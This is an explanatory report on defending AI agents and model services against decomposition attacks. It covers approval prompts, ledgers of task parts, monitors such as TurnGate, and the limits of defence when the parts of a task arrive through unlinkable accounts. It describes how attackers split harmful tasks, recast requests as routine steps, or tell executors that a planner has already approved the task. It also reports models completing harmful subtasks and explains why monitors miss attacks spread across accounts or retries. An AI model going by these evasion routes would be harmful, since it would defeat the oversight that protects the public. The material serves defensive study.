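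Prudentia can ask for two kinds of permission. Suppose an untrusted email lists ten tasks that each need a consequential action. The agent can open the email and ask Ana to approve each action, which takes ten requests. Or it can ask her once to endorse the email and, if she agrees, do all ten tasks. If the agent needs the email only to answer a question, it can open it without asking, because no consequential action will follow.

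A single endorsement saves Ana nine interruptions, but if the email hides an eleventh task that she overlooks, the agent can carry it out without asking again. With separate approvals, she would at least see that action before it happened.

Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out a similar shortcut for confidentiality. Whether private data should be released depends heavily on the situation, so Prudentia asks about each message. Ana might let Cara have the average salary for the budget but not for a newsletter, and a permanent change to the label would allow both.

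Kolluri and colleagues compared designs by counting the approvals needed across all the AgentDojo tasks that an agent completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark. An agent with a single context label needed 32.4, FIDES 18.8 and Prudentia about 17, so most of the saving came from labels and hidden variables. Showing the rules to the planner made a bigger difference with o4-mini, roughly halving the number of approvals, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%).

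These counts probably understate how often a real user would have to respond, because they leave out failed tasks, and in most of those the agent kept retrying actions that broke the rules. Kolluri and colleagues also assumed, without testing real users, that a person would approve the necessary actions and stop the ones caused by an attack.

That assumption is doubtful if people see many requests. Kolluri and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which users get so used to security prompts that they approve them without thinking. Their evidence comes from studies from 2011 and 2016, and Kravchenko and colleagues cite a 2013 field study of browser warnings, but all of these studies predate today's agents. People who see fewer requests probably read them more carefully, but neither the Prudentia nor the APPA experiments tested this.

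The content of a request matters too, since an attacker may be able to influence the text the user reads. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't change, but leave the screen's design to future work.

It can also be hard to tell afterwards what someone approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that many companies handle approvals in a system outside the agent's workflow. The orchestrator then can't ensure that every route to an action requires approval, and its log may contain the decision but not the evidence the person saw. The paper's design stores the decision inside the workflow and enforces it at the last step before the action takes effect. Its experiments show that this is feasible but don't show that it works better than existing approval systems. For Ana's mail, a useful record would include the figure, the recipient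 and the number of salaries behind the average, so that an auditor could tell whether she had approved an average of twelve salaries or of one.

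## Can labels stop a harmful task that has been split into harmless-looking parts?

An approval covers a single release, but several releases can do harm together. In the earlier example, Cara could work out Dan's salary by comparing two averages. In a decomposition attack, someone deliberately splits a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, sends them separately and combines the answers.

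Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) named the attack in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They argued that testers should measure what an attacker learns from all of a model's answers, not whether any single answer is forbidden. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that the parts can come from different models, so testing each model alone can miss the danger.

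People also split harmful tasks outside the laboratory. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case, reported by Nimmo and colleagues in 2025, in which people used language models at each step of applying for remote jobs under false identities. Each request looked like ordinary help for a job seeker.

### Why the join misses the combination

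Suppose Ana has properly declassified both averages, so Cara may read each one. Denning's model then requires that the join of their labels also allow Cara to read the combined result. In the same way, the join of two public labels is public, even if the two answers together amount to something restricted. More accurate tracking wouldn't help, since both labels are correct.

Designers of multilevel databases, which hold records at several levels of secrecy, have called this the aggregation problem since the 1980s. The usual example is an intelligence agency's phone book. A single number is harmless, but the whole book shows how big the agency is and who works there. If the agency classifies every entry as secret, nobody without clearance can look up a number. If it leaves the entries public, anyone can collect them one at a time. To allow a few entries but not the whole book, the software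 has to record which entries each person has already received.

The Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash published in 1989, uses such a memory for consultants who advise competing companies. It sorts the companies into groups of competitors. A consultant may start with any company, but once she has opened one bank's files, she can't open a rival bank's. She can still open an oil company's files, because it doesn't compete with the bank. The labels on the files never change, but as with the path policies for agents, each decision depends on what happened before.

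### A ledger of parts

The same kind of memory can track the parts of a task. Suppose a forbidden result needs three parts, A, B and C, each harmless on its own. The software labels every answer with the parts it contains and keeps a ledger of the parts each user has received. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar "capability ledger" and counts an attack as successful when the ledger contains every part of a harmful task. A service that has the ledger can block the answer that would complete the set.

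Let L be the parts a user already has, and P the parts in the next answer. The software releases the answer only if

no forbidden set is contained in L ∪ P,

and then adds P to the ledger. With {A, B, C} as the only forbidden set, one user's requests might go like this:

| Request | Parts in the answer | Decision | Ledger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | allowed | A |
| 2 | none | allowed | A |
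| 3 | B | allowed | A, B |
| 4 | C | blocked | A, B |
| 5 | A again | allowed | A, B |

Another user who asks only for C gets it.

These labels still form a lattice, with union as the join, but the check is different. Under Denning's condition, a user who may receive {A, B} and may receive {C} may also receive {A, B, C}, while the ledger allows the first two and blocks their union. The Chinese Wall fits the same scheme if every pair of competitors counts as a forbidden set.

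The rule blocks whichever part comes last, which may not be the most dangerous one. It also stops a researcher who has a good reason to want all three. Like a context label, a ledger only grows, so someone who needed A and B for unrelated jobs a year apart still can't get C.

Writing the list of forbidden sets is a bigger difficulty. People can often split a task in several ways, and each way needs its own entry. An attacker who already knows C, or can get it from another model, needs only A and B. Adding {A, B} to the list would cover that attacker but block many more harmless users. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, point out that nobody can know every harmful goal in advance, so any such list will be incomplete.

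The software also has to recognise a part however the user words the request. Sun and colleagues could define the parts exactly because their 91 harmful tasks are executable and each of the 365 parts has automatic tests. Few tasks outside programming have such tests. The same parts also appear in 11,393 harmless requests that Sun and colleagues collected, so a service can't simply refuse every request for them.

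Finally, the service must know who will combine the answers. A team may share one account, and one attacker may use several accounts that the service can't link to each other.

Parts don't have to be all or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues measure how much closer the answers bring an attacker to one forbidden fact. If the attacker gives the correct answer probability p₀ before asking and p₁ afterwards, the leak is

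p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

With logarithms to base 2, a rise from 1/4 to 1/2 counts as half a bit, and a rise from 1/4 to certainty counts as two bits. Because the logarithm is multiplied by p₁, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts for much more than one from 0.001 to 0.009, although the ratio is the same. A service could limit the expected leak over a fixed number of questions, for instance by withholding answers at random, and more often when they might leak more. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defence that guarantees such a limit also makes the model less useful to harmless users, because the same information serves both harmful and harmless users.

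### When an orchestrator splits the task

Some of this is easier when an orchestrator splits the task. The subtask answers come back to the orchestrator, so the software can identify what combines them. It also has access to the parent task (the user's original request) and can evaluate it before any subtask exists.

A subagent might notice harm that the orchestrator misses, but by default it sees only its own subtask. Some designers limit what subagents see on purpose. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system in which the agents that do the work never see the original task. This keeps their job narrow and simple enough for smaller, cheaper models.

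*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured what a subagent may miss as a result. Its 300 computer tasks all have innocent instructions, but something in the surroundings makes each one harmful, such as an email that turns out to be a phishing attempt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and in 92.7% as part of a multi-agent system.

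To find out why, Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but had carried out as a subagent. They then gave Sonnet these tasks on its own again, with three versions of the instruction:

| What Sonnet received | Tasks with a harmful result |
|---|---|
| The user's original instruction | 27.9% |
| All the orchestrator's subtasks, joined into one text | 79.1% |
| An instruction that Sonnet had reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

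The gap would be smaller for tasks in general, because these 43 were chosen for showing it. But in the last row, Sonnet couldn't recover the part of the request that would have warned it, even with the complete list of subtasks and a screenshot. If subagents need to know the parent task, the system therefore has to pass it on, since they may not be able to work it out.

Subtask size also affects how often the orchestrator refuses. In one test, it refused 5 of 80 tasks when each subtask could take at most two steps on the screen, and 15 when it handed over the whole job at once. Ding and colleagues think that writing out the whole job makes the risk visible, whereas an instruction to type a username looks harmless. The subagent refused only one or two tasks at any subtask size.

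Repeating the original request seems to help a single agent refuse unsafe requests. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied agents that receive an unsafe request with an image and then call tools. As tool results accumulate, the request seems to lose its influence on the agent's decision to refuse. Showing the agent the request and image again just before its final answer reduced failures to refuse.

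Whatever else the orchestrator passes on with the parent task also matters. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a planner turn harmful requests into steps for an executor. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner and GPT-4o-mini as the executor, the executor complied in 6.3% of cases when the planner had refused and in 78.6% when the planner had written steps. It complied with 64.4% of the same set of requests when it received them directly. The last two figures aren't quite comparable, because the planner probably wrote steps for the milder requests. But the results suggest that the planner's refusals made the system safer and that turning requests into steps did not.

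In some runs, the executor's instructions said that the planner had already validated and approved the task. Compliance fell sharply when the instructions told the executor to evaluate the task independently instead. Developers could easily make this change, but the evidence comes from small models that only wrote text, without tools. The model that judged the answers also rated 13 to 28 percentage points more of them as compliant than two other judges did.

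In practice, a delegation system would give a subagent both its subtask and the parent task, but none of these experiments tested that. The results make it plausible that subagents would refuse more often if they saw both, but don't show by how much.

A parent task can contain restricted details, such as the name of an employee on sick leave, so it needs a label like any other data. If a subagent isn't allowed to read the parent task, the software could keep it and compare each subtask with it, much as DelegateGuard keeps a record of the purpose of the work.

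Above all, the parent task helps only if it reveals what the user wants. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests that the attacker had reworded as routine work. Across 114 scenarios, the rewording raised compliance by 16 to 24 points in models from three of the four developers they tested, but made no difference with Claude. A subagent that receives a disguised parent task has no more information about the user's aim than the orchestrator had.

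### When the user splits the task

If a user splits the task beforehand, the service receives only the parts, with no parent task whose label they could inherit. The service then has to infer the whole task from the parts. It usually does this with a monitor, a separate model that reads the conversation and can block it.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless comparison. Someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions seem to have little in common, but someone who saw them all could infer the project.

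Liao and colleagues also gave four models one question from a split task, along with others from the same task, and asked whether the task behind them was harmful. With one other question, the models recognised 28% to 47% of the harmful tasks, and with five others, 62% to 78%. The questions in this test were already grouped by task, but a real service has to find the related ones among everything else the user has asked.

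Brown and colleagues tested monitors under conditions closer to that. They built a benchmark of biology and cybersecurity questions that well-protected models refuse and weaker models can't answer. GPT-5 correctly answered about 1% of the biology questions when asked directly, while an attacker using decomposition got about half of them right.

AUC measures how well a monitor separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard, Meta's model for classifying text as safe or unsafe, reached 0.60 on single requests from decomposition attacks. Training it on such attacks raised its AUC to 0.76.

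Their alternative scores every request for how harmful it looks, keeps up to 30 of each user's highest-scoring requests in a buffer, and has a model judge them together. An early suspicious request therefore doesn't drop out just because many others follow. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for whole users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the extra context seems to help a stronger model more. When an attack made up only a small part of a user's requests, false alarms increased a lot for every classifier.

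### Stopping the answer that completes the set

A monitor that assesses whole users may flag somebody only after they have all the parts. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues introduced sequential monitors, which work during the conversation. After each new request, a model reads everything the user has asked so far and judges whether the requests add up to something harmful.

These monitors don't read the model's answers. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic limitation in *One Turn Too Late*. The same questions can be harmless if the model answers in general terms and dangerous if it supplies every detail. In the ledger's terms, a monitor that reads only requests must infer which parts the user received.

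Their own monitor, TurnGate, checks the conversation and the model's draft answer before the user sees the draft. It is meant to detect the first turn at which the conversation, including the draft, would give a capable person enough to reach the harmful goal. The ledger would block C at this same point, but TurnGate learns to recognise the point from examples and needs no list of forbidden sets.

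Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful conversations, with the decisive turn marked in each, and 8,000 harmless ones that use similar technical language. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to let every earlier turn pass and to block at the decisive one. The training penalised it for missing that turn, for blocking too soon and for blocking a harmless conversation. On new conversations, the monitors compared as follows (in percent):

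| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at the decisive turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sequential monitor with Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 83.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

TurnGate missed less than half as many attacks and blocked less than half as many harmless conversations as the sequential monitor with GPT-5.2, a much larger model. However, TurnGate had the advantage of training on attacks from the same generator as the test attacks. Blocking one in six harmless conversations would be far too much for a public service, but these conversations were meant to resemble attacks, and ordinary ones would presumably cause fewer false alarms.

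The results were worse when conditions changed. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. Learning from examples therefore still requires knowing in advance what to look for. When an attacker reacted to each block, 26% of attacks succeeded after one round of attempts and just under 68% after five.

### Timing and false alarms

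Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on agents that use tools, with about 6,200 artificial conversations. Some contain decomposition attacks, including ones from the data set of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, and others contain prompt injections. A monitor gets credit for good timing only if its first alarm falls between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completes the goal. The table gives results with the model Gemma 4 when at most 10% of harmless conversations may raise an alarm:

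| What the monitor judges | Decomposition attacks flagged | Flagged at the right time | AUC on prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current action, without the history | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The intent of the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| The agent's current action, with the history | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Passages that another model call picks from the history | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |

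The history helps here too. The monitor that judges the intent of the whole conversation flags far more attacks than the sequential monitors did in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably because the harmless conversations in the TurnGate data closely resemble attacks.

Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often at a preparatory step that did no harm by itself. Some count as early only because of how timing is defined, since the monitor in the second row often raises its alarm at the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. An early alarm stops the attack, but the monitor would also interrupt people whose harmless conversations begin the same way. The percentages for timing are somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the best threshold on the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the percentages fell by about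 12 points on average.

The score in the last column is low because the harmless version of each prompt injection still contains the planted instruction, though the agent ignores it. The text is therefore nearly the same in both versions, and a monitor that rates only how harmful the text sounds has little to distinguish them by. A monitor that rates the agent's actions can tell them apart. But with most models, even monitors of this kind raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of cases where the agent refused the first harmful request of a decomposition attack.

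False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than they appear in the table, because real attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 95% of attacks but also flags 10% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would point to a real attack. A service could use an alarm like this to start a closer check, but could hardly justify closing an account because of it.

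## What can a provider do when the parts arrive through separate accounts?

Most of these monitors, like the ledger of parts, work from a single user's history. If the parts of a task arrive through three accounts that the provider can't connect, each history contains only one harmless part, so a monitor has nothing to combine it with. Sun and colleagues studied how well any defence could do in this situation. Their results are discouraging, but they depend on assumptions about harmless users, and a provider can change some of the conditions.

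### Who asks and who combines

Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for instance because they come from the same account. An access coalition is the person or people who can combine the answers. One person with three accounts is one coalition that spans three groups, while a shared account may be one group with several coalitions. The service has records only of the groups, but the harm depends on which answers a coalition can combine.

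Suppose again that a forbidden result needs parts A, B and C, and three accounts ask for one part each:

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the service receives | A, B and C, from accounts 1, 2 and 3 | the same |
| Who gets the answers | three strangers | one person |
| If all three answers go out | no harm | the forbidden result is complete |

Every request, time and account detail is the same in both worlds, so any rule based on those records makes the same decisions in both. Releasing all three answers lets the attack succeed in the second world, while blocking any of them turns away a harmless user in the first. More analysis of the same records doesn't help, because risk scores, summaries and even the model's draft answers would also be identical.

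Real attackers may leave traces that ordinary users don't, such as similar wording or timing, and a service can use those traces. The argument shows that a defence needs some trace of this kind, because knowing exactly what each request provides isn't enough.

### The limit for a single attempt

To find the best result any defender could achieve, Sun and colleagues imagine one that has unlimited computing power and the complete history of requests, and always recognizes which part each request provides. The only things it doesn't know are what requests will come later and who will combine the answers. They also assume that harmless users ask for the same parts, and that nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's request from these "matched" harmless ones.

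Stopping an attack then means turning away a fixed minimum number of harmless users. Suppose 10 harmless users ask for part A, 20 for B and 40 for C. If the service always blocks A, it stops the attack and turns away 10 harmless users. Blocking B or C instead would turn away more, so the minimum for this task is 10. If the service blocks A half the time, at random, it stops half the attacks and turns away five harmless users on average.

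For a set of tasks, these prices add up. With one attempt at each part, the lowest achievable success rate for attacks on the least protected task is

success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of matched harmless requests that the service blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop every task, if it blocked the part of each task that the fewest harmless users want.

In Sun and colleagues' data, D is 1,998 and there are 11,393 matched requests. Blocking 1% of them makes B about 114, so the success rate is 1 − 114/1,998, or about 94%. To stop every attack, the service would have to block 17.5% of the matched requests.

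The formula assumes that tasks have no parts in common. If they do, one block can stop several tasks, but this only moderately reduces the number of blocks needed. When 80% of the parts were shared, stopping every task still required blocking 13.4% of the matched requests.

### Why returning users help and retries hurt

A provider can defend much better if harmless users return through accounts it recognises. It can then serve the familiar accounts and block one necessary part of each task when a new account asks for it. In the most favourable arrangement that Sun and colleagues tried, all harmless requests for a part came from one stable group, and this rule stopped every single-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matched requests. When every harmless user also arrived through a new account, the same protection required blocking 17.5% of them. In randomly generated arrangements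 between these extremes, blocking at most 1% of the matched requests left attacks with a median success rate of about 80%.

Retries take much of this advantage away. To keep a part from an attacker for good, the service has to refuse every further attempt. Harmless users try again after a refusal too, so they collect more refusals, and the same budget has to cover all of them. If everybody may make up to R attempts, the limit becomes

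success = max(0, 1 − β / (d · (R − (R − 1)β))),

where β is the share of matched requests that the service may block and d is the share it would have to block to stop every single-attempt attack. With β at 1% and d at 0.8%, the lowest achievable success rate is zero for one attempt, 37% for two and 92% for sixteen.

Part of this rise comes from how one counts refusals of harmless users. If the service counts each harmless user once, and only if that user never gets an answer, the limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts. An ideal defender could therefore keep its advantage by refusing the same users every time, though this would shut them out completely.

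The practical defences did worse. In a test that favoured the defender, one let through 8.75% of attacks on the first attempt and another let through none. With a second attempt allowed, about 99% of attacks succeeded against both. The service can't easily learn from such failures, because it can't tell whether a block stopped an attacker or a harmless user.

### Ten policies and 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues screened 491 invented programming tasks and kept 262 that met these conditions: commercial models refused the complete task, a weaker model failed at it alone, and the parts worked together when requested separately. For 91 of these tasks, every part had at least ten matched harmless requests. They used most of the 91 to train and adjust the defences, leaving 21 for the main test. A second test used 23 tasks from families left out of training and adjustment.

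A policy counted as usable if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The ten policies ranged from no defence at all to a ledger with perfect knowledge of the part each request provides. The table shows some of the results for a single attempt, in percent, along with a reference that also has information about who combines the answers:

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded, main test | Matched requests blocked | Attacks that succeeded, new families | Matched requests blocked |
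|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Model that judges a running summary of requests | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
| Ledger that recognises parts by similarity | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Ledger with perfect recognition, shared by all accounts | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Reference that knows who combines the answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the ten policies stopped a useful share of attacks within both limits. The running summary was the best usable policy in the main test, and it let through nearly 98% of attacks. On the new families, at least 99% of attacks succeeded against every usable policy on the first attempt, and all succeeded by the second.

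The perfect ledger stops every attack, but it also blocks about a quarter of the matched requests because it adds up strangers' requests as if they came from one person. A separate ledger for each account blocks nothing. The reference in the last row, which nobody could build, stops every attack without blocking any matched requests, so the missing information is about who sends the requests rather than what they contain.

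The other measurements support this. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for parts from ordinary traffic very well, with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. But across 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, the median setting blocked attackers' requests only about 3% more often than matched requests.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The matched requests, which matter most, are attack requests that Sun and colleagues had models rewrite for harmless contexts. Tests confirmed that the answers provided the same parts. There are no public data on how many real users make such requests. With only one matched request for each attack request, the running-summary policy did much better on the new families, where 40% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, though 84% did after five.

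The refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests are counted. In one replay, matched requests made up only 0.06% of harmless traffic, so the perfect shared ledger would have refused about 0.016% of all harmless requests. Sun and colleagues object that dividing by all harmless traffic understates the burden of the defence. They have a point, because the refusals would fall mainly on people doing legitimate work of the same kind, such as security testers. But a provider might accept that burden for a sufficiently dangerous task. The 0.06% also comes from the design of the replay, not from a real service.

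The defences also had to decide from requests alone, although some of the original designs use answers or tool activity too. A defence that reads the answers could withhold a dangerous detail. Four of the policies used the same small judging model, with 2 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably recognise parts better, but it would still lack the information in the table's last row. The tasks were all synthetic programming tasks run on a local machine, so the exact rates may not apply to biology or fraud.

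### Finding related requests by their meaning

Other researchers report better results when the parts of an attack have something recognisable in common. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve earlier requests with the same hidden aim as a new one, even if the requests share few words, as with the questions about batteries and sensors for one robot. A second model then judges the new request together with the retrieved ones.

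A judge based on Qwen3-8B detected 52% of the harmful cases with one retrieved request and 74% with five. With five, 91% of its alarms were correct, though that share would be lower at real attack rates.

Look-alike requests reduced accuracy more than unrelated traffic did. When Liao and colleagues hid the requests among 50,000 real ones, the top result belonged to the right task about 96% of the time. Adding five look-alike requests from other tasks for each search lowered this to 77%. For harmful tasks, the best retriever they tested was right only 62% of the time under the hardest conditions. They present the method as a way to select cases for review, not as a complete defence.

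Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, go further and assume that the service has no account information at all. For each request, TwinGate works like this:

1. One model encodes the literal meaning of the request, and another encodes its likely aim.
2. If the literal meaning is almost the same as that of an earlier request, TwinGate repeats the earlier decision. This keeps it from blocking common harmless questions.
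3. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its likely aim is close enough to that of any earlier request.
4. It stores both encodings and the decision for later comparisons.

The second model learned from thousands of split harmful tasks to place parts of the same task close together and to keep harmless requests away from them. On new tasks, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one test, the first block came on average between the second and third part, so the user had already received some answers.

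These figures seem to contradict the experiment by Sun and colleagues, where an adapted TwinGate blocked nothing. This was partly because the adapted version read only the first 64 tokens of each request, usually less than 5% of the text. But a repaired version still had no setting that stopped attacks within both limits. The difference in harmless requests probably matters more. Sun, Li and colleagues didn't match their harmless requests to the parts of attacks, so a shared aim was better evidence of an attack in their test. Ordinary code has many harmless uses, so matching by meaning probably works better for specialised requests that few other people make.

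*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar activity from different accounts while the agents are running. A second model reviews a group only when enough suspicious activity has built up, so about 99% of requests have almost no delay. With ten times as much harmless activity as harmful, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly interrupted 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. With a hundred times as much, it caught 66% at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor. Real attacks are presumably rarer still, and Brown and colleagues say the method helps but doesn't solve the problem.

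All three methods need a searchable history of many people's requests, which is a privacy risk. TwinGate worked nearly as well when it kept only a quarter of the history, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) describes a related method that compares writing habits and other clues. It recommends using the results to rank sessions for human review instead of blocking anyone automatically, and warns that stored records of writing habits can be sensitive.

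### Linking accounts or limiting what leaves

Sun and colleagues name several remedies that add the missing information or limit what people can combine, but test none of them. The most direct is to link accounts more reliably. A ledger for each user already helps when an attacker keeps one account. Isak and Dressman (2026) built one in *Magnet* that caught 75% of attacks spread over several sessions, while a monitor that judged each session alone caught 45%. They suggest that payment details, device fingerprints or internet addresses could also connect accounts. But an office or a family may share an address, and a ledger that merges their requests could block people who have never exchanged an answer.

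An official identity document links accounts more strongly. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for a few uses, which require a physical government photo ID (not a digital ID or student card) and sometimes a live selfie. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a policy change affects a small group of flagged accounts and that users have criticised the data retention of Persona, which runs the checks. Such a check helps against split tasks only if the provider uses it to connect accounts, and Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who somebody is. Even if a provider could link all of one person's accounts, it couldn't tell from those links whether that person shares answers with someone else or also uses another provider.

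Making new accounts harder to open instead limits how many unfamiliar accounts and fresh attempts a person can have. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), OpenAI requires organisations that use its programming interface to verify a physical ID, and each ID can verify only one organisation in 90 days. This should make returning accounts more informative, and Sun and colleagues found that defence can work under that condition. It also burdens honest newcomers, who have no history to show that they can be trusted. Huxiu expects that unverified users will get only limited basic functions. Privacy-preserving credentials, another remedy on the list, might let people prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are.

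With scoped authorisation, a provider would give certain answers only to approved people for approved purposes. For example, a security company could get help testing its own systems, while an unknown account could not. The provider then doesn't have to guess who will combine the answers, but independent researchers and students may struggle to get approval.

The provider can also control how people use the outputs. It might run sensitive code in its own isolated sandbox and return only the test results. The parts then stay in the sandbox, where the provider can label them and check any combination before releasing it. This works for a company that only wants its software tested, but not for a developer who needs the code itself.
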